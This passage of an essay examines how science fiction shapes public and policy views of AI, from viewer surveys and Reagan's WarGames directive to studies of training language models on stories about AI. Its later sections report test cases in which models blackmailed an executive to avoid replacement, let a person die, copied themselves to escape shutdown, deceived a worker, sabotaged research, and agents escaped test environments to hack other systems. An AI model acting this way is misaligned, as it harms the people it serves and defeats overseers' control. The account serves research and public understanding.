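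These groups differed more, and more surprisingly, in two other ways. Among people with a clear opinion on AI's future, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more likely to say they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI (42 per cent against 15 per cent). More than half of respondents called *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, realistic, but only 35 per cent said so of the *Terminator* films, so finding portrayals of AI realistic evidently doesn't have to mean believing *The Terminator*.

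People who watch more science fiction tend to be more enthusiastic about more speculative technologies. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (2025), Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans in February 2024 about mind uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Each step up in science-fiction viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who watched nearly every day therefore scored almost a full point higher on mind uploading than people who hardly watched.

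That does not fit easily with the idea that viewers simply absorb a story's moral. The television series *Black Mirror* contains some of the best-known stories about mind uploading, and in several of them someone imprisons or tortures the copied mind. Brewer and Cuddy suggest that even a frightening story can make a technology seem vivid and possible. For terraforming, the link with support worked through immersion, or how absorbed people said they felt while watching.

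| Survey | People | Outcome | Link with science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Lee | 1,541 in the US, 2015 | Fear of robots and AI | More viewing, more fear |
| Horstmann and Krämer | 433 Europeans | Expecting robots to be a threat | More hostile robots known, more threat expected |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,205 in the US, interviewed twice in 2020 | Change in support for AI | None on average |
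| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 in the US, 2020 | Belief that AI could take over the world | None for people informed by entertainment |
| Brewer and Cuddy | 1,015 in the US, 2024 | Support for mind uploading and terraforming | More viewing, more support |

Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish fear of AI from support for it. A person can be afraid of AI and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps because of that fear.

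### What a correlation can't show

All but one of these surveys questioned people only once. People choose what they watch, and fans of science fiction differed from other people before they saw the films.

A survey can find that people who watch a lot of science fiction worry more about intelligent machines, even if films change nobody's mind. In an imaginary town of 1,000 people, 200 worry about intelligent machines, and half of them watch a lot of science fiction because the subject grips them. Only a quarter of the other 800 watch as much. The town then has 300 heavy viewers, of whom 100, or a third, are worried. Of the 700 light viewers, 100 are worried, or a seventh. A survey of the town would show that heavy viewers are more than twice as likely to worry.

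Selection can also hide a real effect. Many fans like gadgets, which makes them less fearful to begin with. If the films then frighten them a little, they may end up as worried as everyone else, and the survey will show no relationship. Selection may also explain the enthusiasm for mind uploading, since someone who would love to live in a computer has a good reason to watch programmes about it.

Researchers try to deal with this by adjusting for other differences between people. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income, education, politics, religion, trust in scientists and several other things, but they could not adjust for what they didn't measure, such as a taste for frightening ideas. Interviewing people twice removes much of the problem, because researchers can set aside the opinions people already held. But cultivation is supposed to take years, and another six months of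 science fiction may not further change the views of a 50-year-old fan who has watched it since childhood.

The viewing question is also very imprecise. Most of these researchers asked how often people watch science fiction, so someone who rewatches *Star Trek: The Next Generation* every evening gets the same score as someone who rewatches *The Terminator*. If *Star Trek* reassures people and *The Terminator* alarms them, the effects will cancel out in the average.

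### Experiments on viewers

An experiment avoids the problem of selection by randomly assigning people to groups that see different material. Each group then has roughly the same mix of fans and sceptics, so a later difference in opinion between the groups must come from what the researcher showed them or from chance.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the experiment most relevant to Skynet. In 2013 they had the polling company YouGov question a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots", which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to Pintér, the researchers tested whether opinion depended on how they framed the subject, and whether first prompting people to think about science fiction changed it. Neither the framing nor the prompt had a significant effect by itself.

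People who consumed a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, particularly when they had just been thinking about science fiction. People who watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to be opposed than people who watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

The experimenters could randomly choose who thought about science fiction before answering, but not who had spent years watching it. Their most striking result is therefore another correlation, which may arise because people who dislike military technology prefer films in which it goes wrong. The effect of the reminder is more informative, because it suggests that experienced viewers remember many of these stories and draw on them when something brings them to mind.

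People can also oppose killer robots without having an irrational fear of AI. A viewer might reasonably learn from *WarGames* that a computer can mistake a simulation for an attack, and want a person to decide whether to launch weapons.

In 2021, James Bingaman and colleagues tested how text and pictures together affect support for AI. According to Brewer and colleagues, participants read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, a source of uncontrollable harm. The text appeared with either menacing images, including Skynet and Ultron, or images of harmless helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with the harmless robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming text with the menacing images.

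This is good evidence that fictional images can strengthen a message they match. A newspaper that puts a picture of the Terminator above an article on AI risk is probably making the article more alarming. The experiment is weaker evidence about films, because the participants saw still pictures next to an argument and gave their opinions soon afterwards. It is not known whether the effect would have lasted a week.

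Another study shows why a comparison group matters. In 2024, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini showed films to 128 engineering students, gave them an article about humans and robots, and asked what they expected. About 77 per cent thought that mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér objects that there is no way to tell what the students believed beforehand. Engineering students may well have had these expectations already.

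A real test of cultivation would randomly assign people to years of stories about hostile computers, stories about friendly ones, or neither. This would be impractical, and researchers would struggle to find unexposed people for the last group. One student in Budapest told the interviewers, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others who avoid science fiction had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from friends or internet jokes. If the stories reach people who don't watch them, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the stories' influence.

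### Do stories make people trust machines too much?

Fictional computers are often frightening, but even more of them are impressively accurate. HAL claims to be incapable of error, and in Star Trek a court nearly convicts Captain Kirk on the evidence of a computer log. Audiences could come to trust machines too much, which might do more harm in daily life than fear of an uprising, because people who are afraid of a computer will at least check its output.

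People tend to credit machines with precision and logic more than with feeling. Horstmann and Krämer cite a survey of more than 2,000 people, most of whom expected robots to be precise, reliable, rational and perfectionist, and did not expect them to be alive or able to feel. In another study they cite, people who imagined a household robot described it as efficient, reliable and precise more often than as caring or sociable. About half of the Americans surveyed by Nader and colleagues said AI can think logically and solve problems, but only 7 per cent said it can feel emotion.

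People also overestimate what machines already do. Nader and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which 88 per cent of respondents believed that robots in the United States were operating on patients autonomously, though robotic surgery at the time needed a surgeon to control it.

There is little evidence that fiction causes this. The Toronto researchers who counted conversations on *Star Trek* did not test its viewers. Horstmann and Krämer came closer, using a single measure of experience with robots that combined how many fictional robots people knew, how often they had seen reports about real ones, and how often they had met one. Knowledge of fictional robots contributed the most to this measure. People who scored higher on it expected robots to have greater skills, and people who expected greater skills were more ready to imagine robots in their own lives.

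The link between experience and expected skill had a strength of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that experience predicts expectations almost perfectly. That is quite substantial for a survey of this kind. But the measure of experience combines fiction with news and real encounters, and the 433 participants volunteered through Facebook and similar channels. Skill also differs from accuracy, since a robot that can cook, drive and translate may still make mistakes at all three. None of these researchers reported whether people who watch more science fiction think that computers make fewer errors.

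People's faith in machines also has simpler explanations. Pocket calculators and cash registers almost never get a sum wrong, and most people have used them far more often than they have watched *2001*. The stories are mostly about machines that fail after someone has called them infallible. HAL is wrong about the antenna unit, Multivac misjudges Bakst, and WOPR can't tell a game from a war. A viewer who followed the plot should trust computers less. People may remember the calm voice and the instant answers better than the plot, but nobody seems to have tested this.

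A simple experiment could test whether such scenes affect people's trust in computers. Researchers could show one group a scene with a reliable computer, another a scene with a faulty one, and a third no scene. Right afterward, all three groups would solve problems with the help of a computer that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers would count how often they accepted its mistakes.

One result in the European survey suggests that confidence with real technology makes people more realistic about robots. Among people with the same level of experience with robots, those who felt competent with technical devices had lower expectations of robots' skills, while those who merely liked gadgets had higher ones.

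### Has using AI replaced watching it?

Most of the surveys on fear and support date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many respondents had never knowingly used anything more advanced than a voice assistant. By June 2025, more than 500 million people were using OpenAI's free tools every week, according to the company.

Vicsek and Pinter have the most direct evidence of what this changed, because they interviewed 30 students in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25. In the first round, students mostly saw AI as something from the future, and often relied mainly on science fiction to think about it. Some said they had only used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and didn't regard it as real AI. In the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by computers.

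Students in the first round often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future. By the second round, this assumption had mostly disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

Some students thought that using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, while others reasoned that if a computer could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might have been right. The interviews can't isolate the effect of using AI, because the two rounds involved different people, and both the technology and the news about it had changed between them. The sample of sixty students in one city shows that such a shift happens, but not how common it is.

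An older study of robots found a similar pattern. Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues interviewed people in 2013 as they met a real robot built to find its way around a city. Films had given the participants high expectations and some fears, and Pintér reports that both became more realistic during the encounter.

Films had long been growing less prominent in press coverage of AI. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that the connection between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Pintér thinks the likely reason is the success of *Terminator 2* in 1991. Another study of nearly forty years of coverage found that the focus moved from games such as chess to films in the 1990s, and then to products people could buy.

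Entertainment remains relevant to public views of AI. In June 2025, a polling platform surveyed 1,000 American adults for OpenAI. About two-thirds said they often or sometimes saw AI in films. Fifty-four per cent thought that what they saw was already happening or would happen in time, while 14 per cent said it never would. Twenty-nine per cent said these portrayals made them more optimistic about real AI, 28 per cent said more pessimistic, and 42 per cent said the portrayals made no difference.

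OpenAI has a commercial interest in what the public thinks of AI, though it is not obvious which way that would bias such an evenly split result. A bigger problem is that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Eight of the students in Budapest said science fiction had not affected their thinking, but seven of those eight had brought it up in the interview without being asked. The 42 per cent who reported no effect probably include many people like them, though some may be right.

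Where people can compare the films with AI they have used, their own experience seems to be outweighing the films. Anyone who uses a chatbot for a month learns that it can write a decent letter and that it sometimes makes things up, and no film will persuade them otherwise. But they learn very little from using today's chatbots about a computer that is far more capable than any person and controls something important. The students who tried to picture such a computer in 2024 and 2025 still thought of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

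## How the imagery enters policy and expert argument about AI risk

Like students, policymakers sometimes think of a film when they picture a dangerous computer. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI and signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. People sometimes say the films led to these policies. There is decent evidence that *WarGames* helped bring about Reagan's directive, but very little that the *Mission: Impossible* film did the same for Biden's order.

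### Reagan's question

Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to the Reagan Library's list of the films he watched as president. It had opened the day before, and Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had arranged the screening. His parents used to have the Reagans to dinner, and he recalls in MEL Magazine's *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he called Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her in a motorcade.

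Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room. He says that when the film ended, everyone waited for somebody else to speak, until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that the payphone scene could, because he had himself got a payphone to work with the ring top of a drinks can, as the young hero does.

Four days later, Reagan met cabinet members, military leaders and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, how the president put down his index cards and retold the plot at length while some legislators tried not to smile. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it, and a week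 later he told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think".

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, responsible for the security of the government's computers and communications. Under the directive, the government was only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, which is milder than Kaplan's account that it put the NSA in charge of every network in the country. Congress still thought this went too far for a spy agency, and later passed a law that cut back the NSA's role.

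### Did the film cause the directive?

Kaplan thinks so. In his account, Reagan's question set off fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings that ended in NSDD-145.

The order of events is clear but proves little by itself, because Reagan watched about fifty films in 1983 and almost anything he signed that year came soon after one. *WarGames* stands out because he asked his top general about it and got an answer.

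It is harder to trace what happened after that answer. A draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. The official who filled in the sheet wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about eleven weeks after Vessey reported back. Neither the film nor the president's question appears in either document.

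The CIA official noticed that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, and thought this changed its scope significantly. The change would make sense if the president had just asked about computers, but also if the NSA, which had prepared the draft, simply wanted broader responsibilities.

The government also had other reasons to act. Nine days after the screening, Reagan signed *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), a directive on wartime communications that officials must have been working on well before he saw the film. In August, newspapers reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers called the 414s had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In October the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified that federal policy on information security was inadequate. Even Kaplan concedes that Reagan's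 question was "as old as the Internet itself" to the people who wrote NSDD-145.

So officials would probably have rewritten the 1977 directive anyway. The film probably made the subject more urgent for them, and it may be the reason the new version covered computers.

Reagan's directive also dealt with only half of the film. In *WarGames*, a boy gets into a military computer by telephone, and the computer then can't tell his game from a war. The directive covers break-ins by foreign spies, terrorists and criminals, but the published text doesn't address whether a computer should control missiles. This is the best-documented case of a film about an all-powerful computer reaching a president.

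David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the boy in *WarGames*, credits the film with a larger effect. He told MEL Magazine that after it came out, both superpowers took their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He gives no example, and the directive doesn't support his claim, although the government has withheld part of it. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan had formed those views long before and watched films for entertainment. But he also thinks *WarGames* strengthened Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons.

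### An expert's warning by way of Hollywood

The warning that reached Reagan was older than the film. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force, wrote that once many people could use a computer over a network, anyone with certain skills could break in. He had also helped design the software at NORAD, the air defence headquarters in the film. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked him whether a boy could reach NORAD's computer by phone, Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open.

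Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, points out in MEL Magazine that the Defense Department had ignored Ware for years and finally took up his warning because the president had seen a film.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He has found other scientists who advised on films hoping to frighten people into action. Advisers on the pandemic film *Contagion* wanted to alert the public to the threat of pandemics. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid strike.

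According to Bankston, congressional committees also watched clips from the film while they were considering the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984 and led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. This is more direct evidence of its influence than anything in the directive, because legislators used the film in their deliberations. But they also had a real case, since one of the 414s had testified to a House committee in September 1983.

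### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

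Reed's remark is mostly a joke, and it allows that Biden may have been worried about AI before he saw the film. The dates suggest that his administration was. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen faked images of himself and heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

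The order fits those demonstrations at least as well as it fits the film. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, which might help against something like the Entity. It also covered labels for AI-generated content, discrimination, privacy and jobs. Reagan's question to Vessey led to a change in policy, but nobody has described Biden asking an official about the film and changing the order because of the answer. Any influence the film had on the order lasted less than fifteen months, because Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

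### "Terminator" as a label

It is easier to establish when a president watched a film, and who was there, than to trace how its imagery affects thousands of journalists, officials and researchers.

In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. They concluded that well-known English-language stories tend to give AI a human body and to promise either paradise or disaster. The Royal Society's write-up, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British news outlets covering AI safety.

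It gives mostly practical reasons. Editors short of time and money choose from a stock of familiar pictures, studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier hits, and disasters make better plots, as the students in Budapest had noticed.

According to the Royal Society, policymakers may respond to such stories because the public cares about them, or may absorb the stories themselves. Misplaced fear could then lead them to over-regulate, or to spend years on rules for something that will never need them, while misplaced hope could lead them to leave an industry unregulated when it needs rules. But some workshop participants thought that public dread of nuclear power had helped, because it pushed the people who worked on it to take safety seriously.

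These are the opinions of well-informed people. The Royal Society describes bad regulation as a possibility, and it didn't measure how often officials have acted on a story.

For a project from the University of York and Queen Mary University of London, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominate discussion of AI and which are missing (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). The work they named most often was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL. They also disliked hopeful stories in which AI solves every problem as if by magic, and all of them thought the swing between extremes was unhelpful. The stories they found missing were often about ordinary things such as gardening, heating a house or caring for elderly people.

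Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what a group of insiders believes about stories rather than the stories themselves. Their interviews show that people who study AI for a living expect *The Terminator* to come up in almost any conversation about the subject, but can't establish that the film misleads the public.

Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complains that in the institute's early days, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She is speaking from memory and probably exaggerating, but her account agrees with what the Royal Society found in Britain. Javorsky thinks the Terminator image misrepresents the danger, because real AI systems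 are not malevolent. The institute now sponsors competitions for stories about AI in which things go well.

Editors can use the Terminator to make an article about AI risk more exciting, but the same reference can help sceptics make the article look silly.

### Does fiction distort the law?

Opponents of strict AI laws sometimes blame science fiction for them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

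1. For decades, films and television series have shown computers and robots that rebel and kill people.
2. These stories make audiences think badly of AI.
3. Frightened voters and lawmakers then favour drastic measures, such as a pause on advanced AI or a federal agency that licenses it.
4. Such measures do harm. A pause may be hard to lift because people tend to stick with whatever is already in place, and licensing may slow innovation.
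5. So lawmakers should allow for the influence of fiction before they decide.

The second step is less certain than it looks. Some surveys link science fiction with fear of AI, but the survey that questioned the same Americans twice found that science fiction had no average effect on their support for AI. There is little evidence for the third step except anecdotes, and the best of these, about Reagan, concerns computer security rather than AI.

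The fourth step may well be true, but it does not depend on fiction. A pause would be just as hard to lift if nobody had ever made a film about robots. Whether a pause would be worth its drawbacks depends on how dangerous AI is, and finding out where people got the idea that it is dangerous can't settle that.

It is also unclear how a lawmaker would follow the advice in the last step. Suppose a senator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. Perhaps she should lower her estimate if *The Terminator* frightened her as a teenager, or raise it if the film taught her to laugh at the subject, as people once laughed at the risk of asteroid impacts. She has no way of knowing which effect was larger, so she would do better to ignore the film and look at the evidence.

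*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of the alarm about AI to competition for attention rather than to films, since a scary story draws a larger audience than a happy one. Scary news stories would have that advantage even if there were no films about hostile computers.

An opinion writer in Asia Times blames *WarGames* and *The Terminator* for Western fear of runaway AI. In Asia, by contrast, he says people usually treat AI as a tool. He also misremembers *WarGames*, writing that the computer decides the only winning move is mutual annihilation, when in the film it decides not to play.

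He misremembers the plot, but his main argument is better. He says an AI model that deceives its testers has found a strategy that scores well and doesn't necessarily want power. Most people who worry about AI could accept that, because such a strategy can still do a great deal of damage. He also recommends outside safety audits, reports on very large training runs, and legal liability for AI companies, as do many of the people he calls alarmists.

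### Indifferent machines

Calling an idea "just science fiction" doesn't refute it, because an idea can appear in a film and still be true. The release of *Contagion* in 2011 was no reason to expect fewer pandemics, and Ware's warning was just as true after Hollywood had used it.

This reply is correct, but it only answers a bad objection. Screenwriters choose disasters because they make good plots, so a film alone is a poor reason to expect anything. Someone who believes in an AI catastrophe still needs an argument that doesn't depend on the film.

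Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report for policymakers, says that such arguments exist and that critics keep missing them. He complains that critics attack film plots instead, and sometimes attribute those plots to researchers who have rejected them. Nearly all the serious writers he surveyed dismiss the robot uprising as a fantasy. They worry about machines that could harm people out of indifference, much as a company that drains a marsh to build an airport kills the frogs without having anything against them.

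The distinction between indifference and hatred is a good one and answers a lot of lazy criticism, but it doesn't separate serious argument from fiction as neatly as Eden would like. Colossus, VIKI and Williamson's humanoids don't hate anyone. Each does harm by pursuing a goal that sounded reasonable. Eden himself makes an exception for *2001* and *Ex Machina*, which he considers subtler and more rational than films about robot armies.

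Scientists worried about AI have sometimes used Hollywood films to draw attention to its dangers. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists tied a newspaper article about those dangers to the release of *Transcendence*, a film in which a dying researcher uploads his mind to a computer. In the same article, they warned readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

An argument about indifferent machines can still be wrong. It holds only if the machine is very capable, it pursues its goal without the limits a person would take for granted, and people can't stop it in time, and critics can deny any of these conditions.

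*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, criticizes the way people retell real experiments as horror stories. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied to the worker about being a robot. Harari left out that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the job.

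The essay makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and he concluded that it didn't want to be shut down. In the transcripts Quanta Magazine examined, the testers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered.

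When the magazine asked him about this, Hinton fell back on a general argument. Any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that people don't behave like that. Someone asked to fetch a coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody stops them.

Mitchell is right that Hinton's conclusion isn't automatic. But a person fetching coffee cares little about the coffee, and also wants to keep their friends and stay out of prison. Hinton's argument is about a machine that may lack those other wants or give them too little weight. Whether real AI systems are like this depends on how developers train them, and an analogy with people can't settle it.

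Mitchell concludes in her essay that there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and trick or destroy people to avoid being switched off, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That exception covers a lot, because companies sell AI agents so that customers can give them goals and leave them to work unsupervised. Colossus endangered its makers by doing what they told it to do, whether or not it had desires of its own. Mitchell seems to see the problem, because she adds that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

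### The films in late 2026

Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

These incidents weaken the claim that worries about uncontrolled AI come mainly from films. They also make some older reassurances look dated. In 2018, the Royal Society thought that many stories about AI dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away" from reality. Eight years later, people lost control of an AI system for a while, which those workshops had identified as one of the main themes of the films.

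Quanta Magazine suspected that AI companies publish frightening test results because the results make good advertising. That may explain why a company would report a chatbot's lie about a puzzle. It explains much less convincingly why one would report a break-in at another company, since the victim can check the claim and a regulator may punish the break-in.

The films haven't become accurate, however. In September 2026, NPR introduced a discussion of killer AI in films, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), by saying that these works "feel more real than ever", but that describes how audiences respond to them. The OpenAI agents that Rojas compared with HAL were persisting with their tasks, and nothing suggests that they hated anyone or were defending themselves. Their behaviour was much closer to that of the indifferent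 machine than to that of Skynet as most people remember it.

Sceptics can still reasonably argue that a break-in is far from a catastrophe, and that a pause or a licensing agency would be the wrong response. But both sides now have real incidents to argue about. Reagan questioned Vessey after seeing the film, but a lawmaker who wants to know whether companies can contain their agents can ask for the test records without having seen it.

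## Language models trained on stories about hostile AI

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why one of them had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in tests. The company thought the model had learned how AIs behave from text that portrays them as evil, and its researchers suspected science fiction in particular. Several news sites then reported that science fiction was to blame. There is decent evidence that training text about AI affects how a language model acts, but nobody has shown that novels and films in particular cause this effect.

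### How a model becomes an assistant

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns only from text. It goes through hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct tokens more likely. The pretrained model can continue a recipe, a sermon or a ransom note, and has no fixed character.

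Developers then train the model on example conversations and reward the answers they prefer, until it usually responds as a helpful assistant would. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) outlines a theory by Marks and colleagues that a model learns many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them. If that is right, every AI described in the pretraining text has some influence on the assistant. When a user tells the model that it is an AI about to be switched off, it may respond as HAL would, unless its assistant training has prepared it for that situation.

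### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four small models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000. They trained the first on ordinary text, nearly all of it from the web. For the second, they filtered out 8 to 9 per cent of the documents to remove text about AI, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus many AI-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

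The researchers then gave every model 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between a harmful action and a harmless one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and deceive the people who check it. For 2,671 of the questions, the added documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 were held out, with no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned anything more general than answers to particular questions.

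This is how often each model chose the harmful action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before assistant training, the good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Filtering also helped. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, adding six points on the questions they matched and nothing on the others. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary model was not much better than chance, and the model trained on bad examples was no better. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so luck might explain the rise from 45 to 51 per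 cent, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45 to 9.

All four models then got the same assistant training, on more than two million example conversations. The last column gives their scores when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples still scored best. But the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs now chose the harmful action less often than either the ordinary model or the one trained on almost nothing about AI. If such stories simply made models bad, it should have chosen the harmful action most often.

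Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behaviour if it has seen a lot of it early on. They also found that timing matters. When they saved the bad examples for the final part of pretraining, using about a tenth as much text, the models chose harmful actions between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. After assistant training and the same instruction, the models still did so about 42 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary model. Science fiction is presumably scattered throughout ordinary training data, as the bad examples were for the model that ended up at 21 per cent.

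These models are far too small to run an email account, so the experiment measured only which of two options they picked. Their assistant training was also simpler than what AI companies use. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about deception and power. The good examples didn't make the model robust either. When the researchers trained all four models on subtly harmful medical advice, each began giving alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

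### Huckleberry Finn's AI companion

Some of the documents added in this experiment were science fiction passages and film plots, but most were other kinds of text, such as research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself. They added kind AIs to public-domain books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a happy and steadfast AI companion. Another set of nearly 29,000 stories featured a virtuous being with an invented name.

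Both sets of stories worked much less well than the documents about dilemmas. The researchers offer several explanations. Most of the text in a story is scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to the design of its successor. The dilemma documents also resembled the test, which may be the main reason they worked better. The held-out questions only partly rule this out, because they also came from writing about AI safety.

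The only part of the study that tested fiction separately gives little support to the idea that fiction has an especially strong effect on language models. That part used stories about kind AIs, though, and stories about hostile ones might be more memorable.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic tested much larger models. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented situations. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's email learns that the company is about to replace it and that the person behind the decision is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek about 80 per cent of the time. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and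 let an executive die.

The researchers had deliberately limited the choices to failure and harm. A real assistant would usually have other options, such as raising an objection with someone else. The scenario still resembles the plot of *2001*, in which HAL also discovers a plan to disconnect him. Reagle's *Claude is HAL* made the comparison when the results came out.

Almost a year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) set out three possible causes. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour when it trained Claude to be helpful and harmless. Claude might have picked it up from training on other tasks. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers now think the gaps are largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat,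 but in the tests the model used tools and acted without supervision.

They think that when Claude faced a situation its safety training didn't cover, it treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. To check this, they changed the AI's name in a related test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name.

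This suggests that the effects of safety training were partly tied to one character. It doesn't show which training texts shaped the other characters. News reports or crime novels could have contributed as much as stories about HAL.

### Better stories

The researchers then tried to change those ideas by training a model on additional text before its chat training. They used 14 million tokens of AI-written stories, about as much text as a hundred novels. In the stories, an AI follows *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The model trained on them misbehaved significantly less than one that went straight to chat training.

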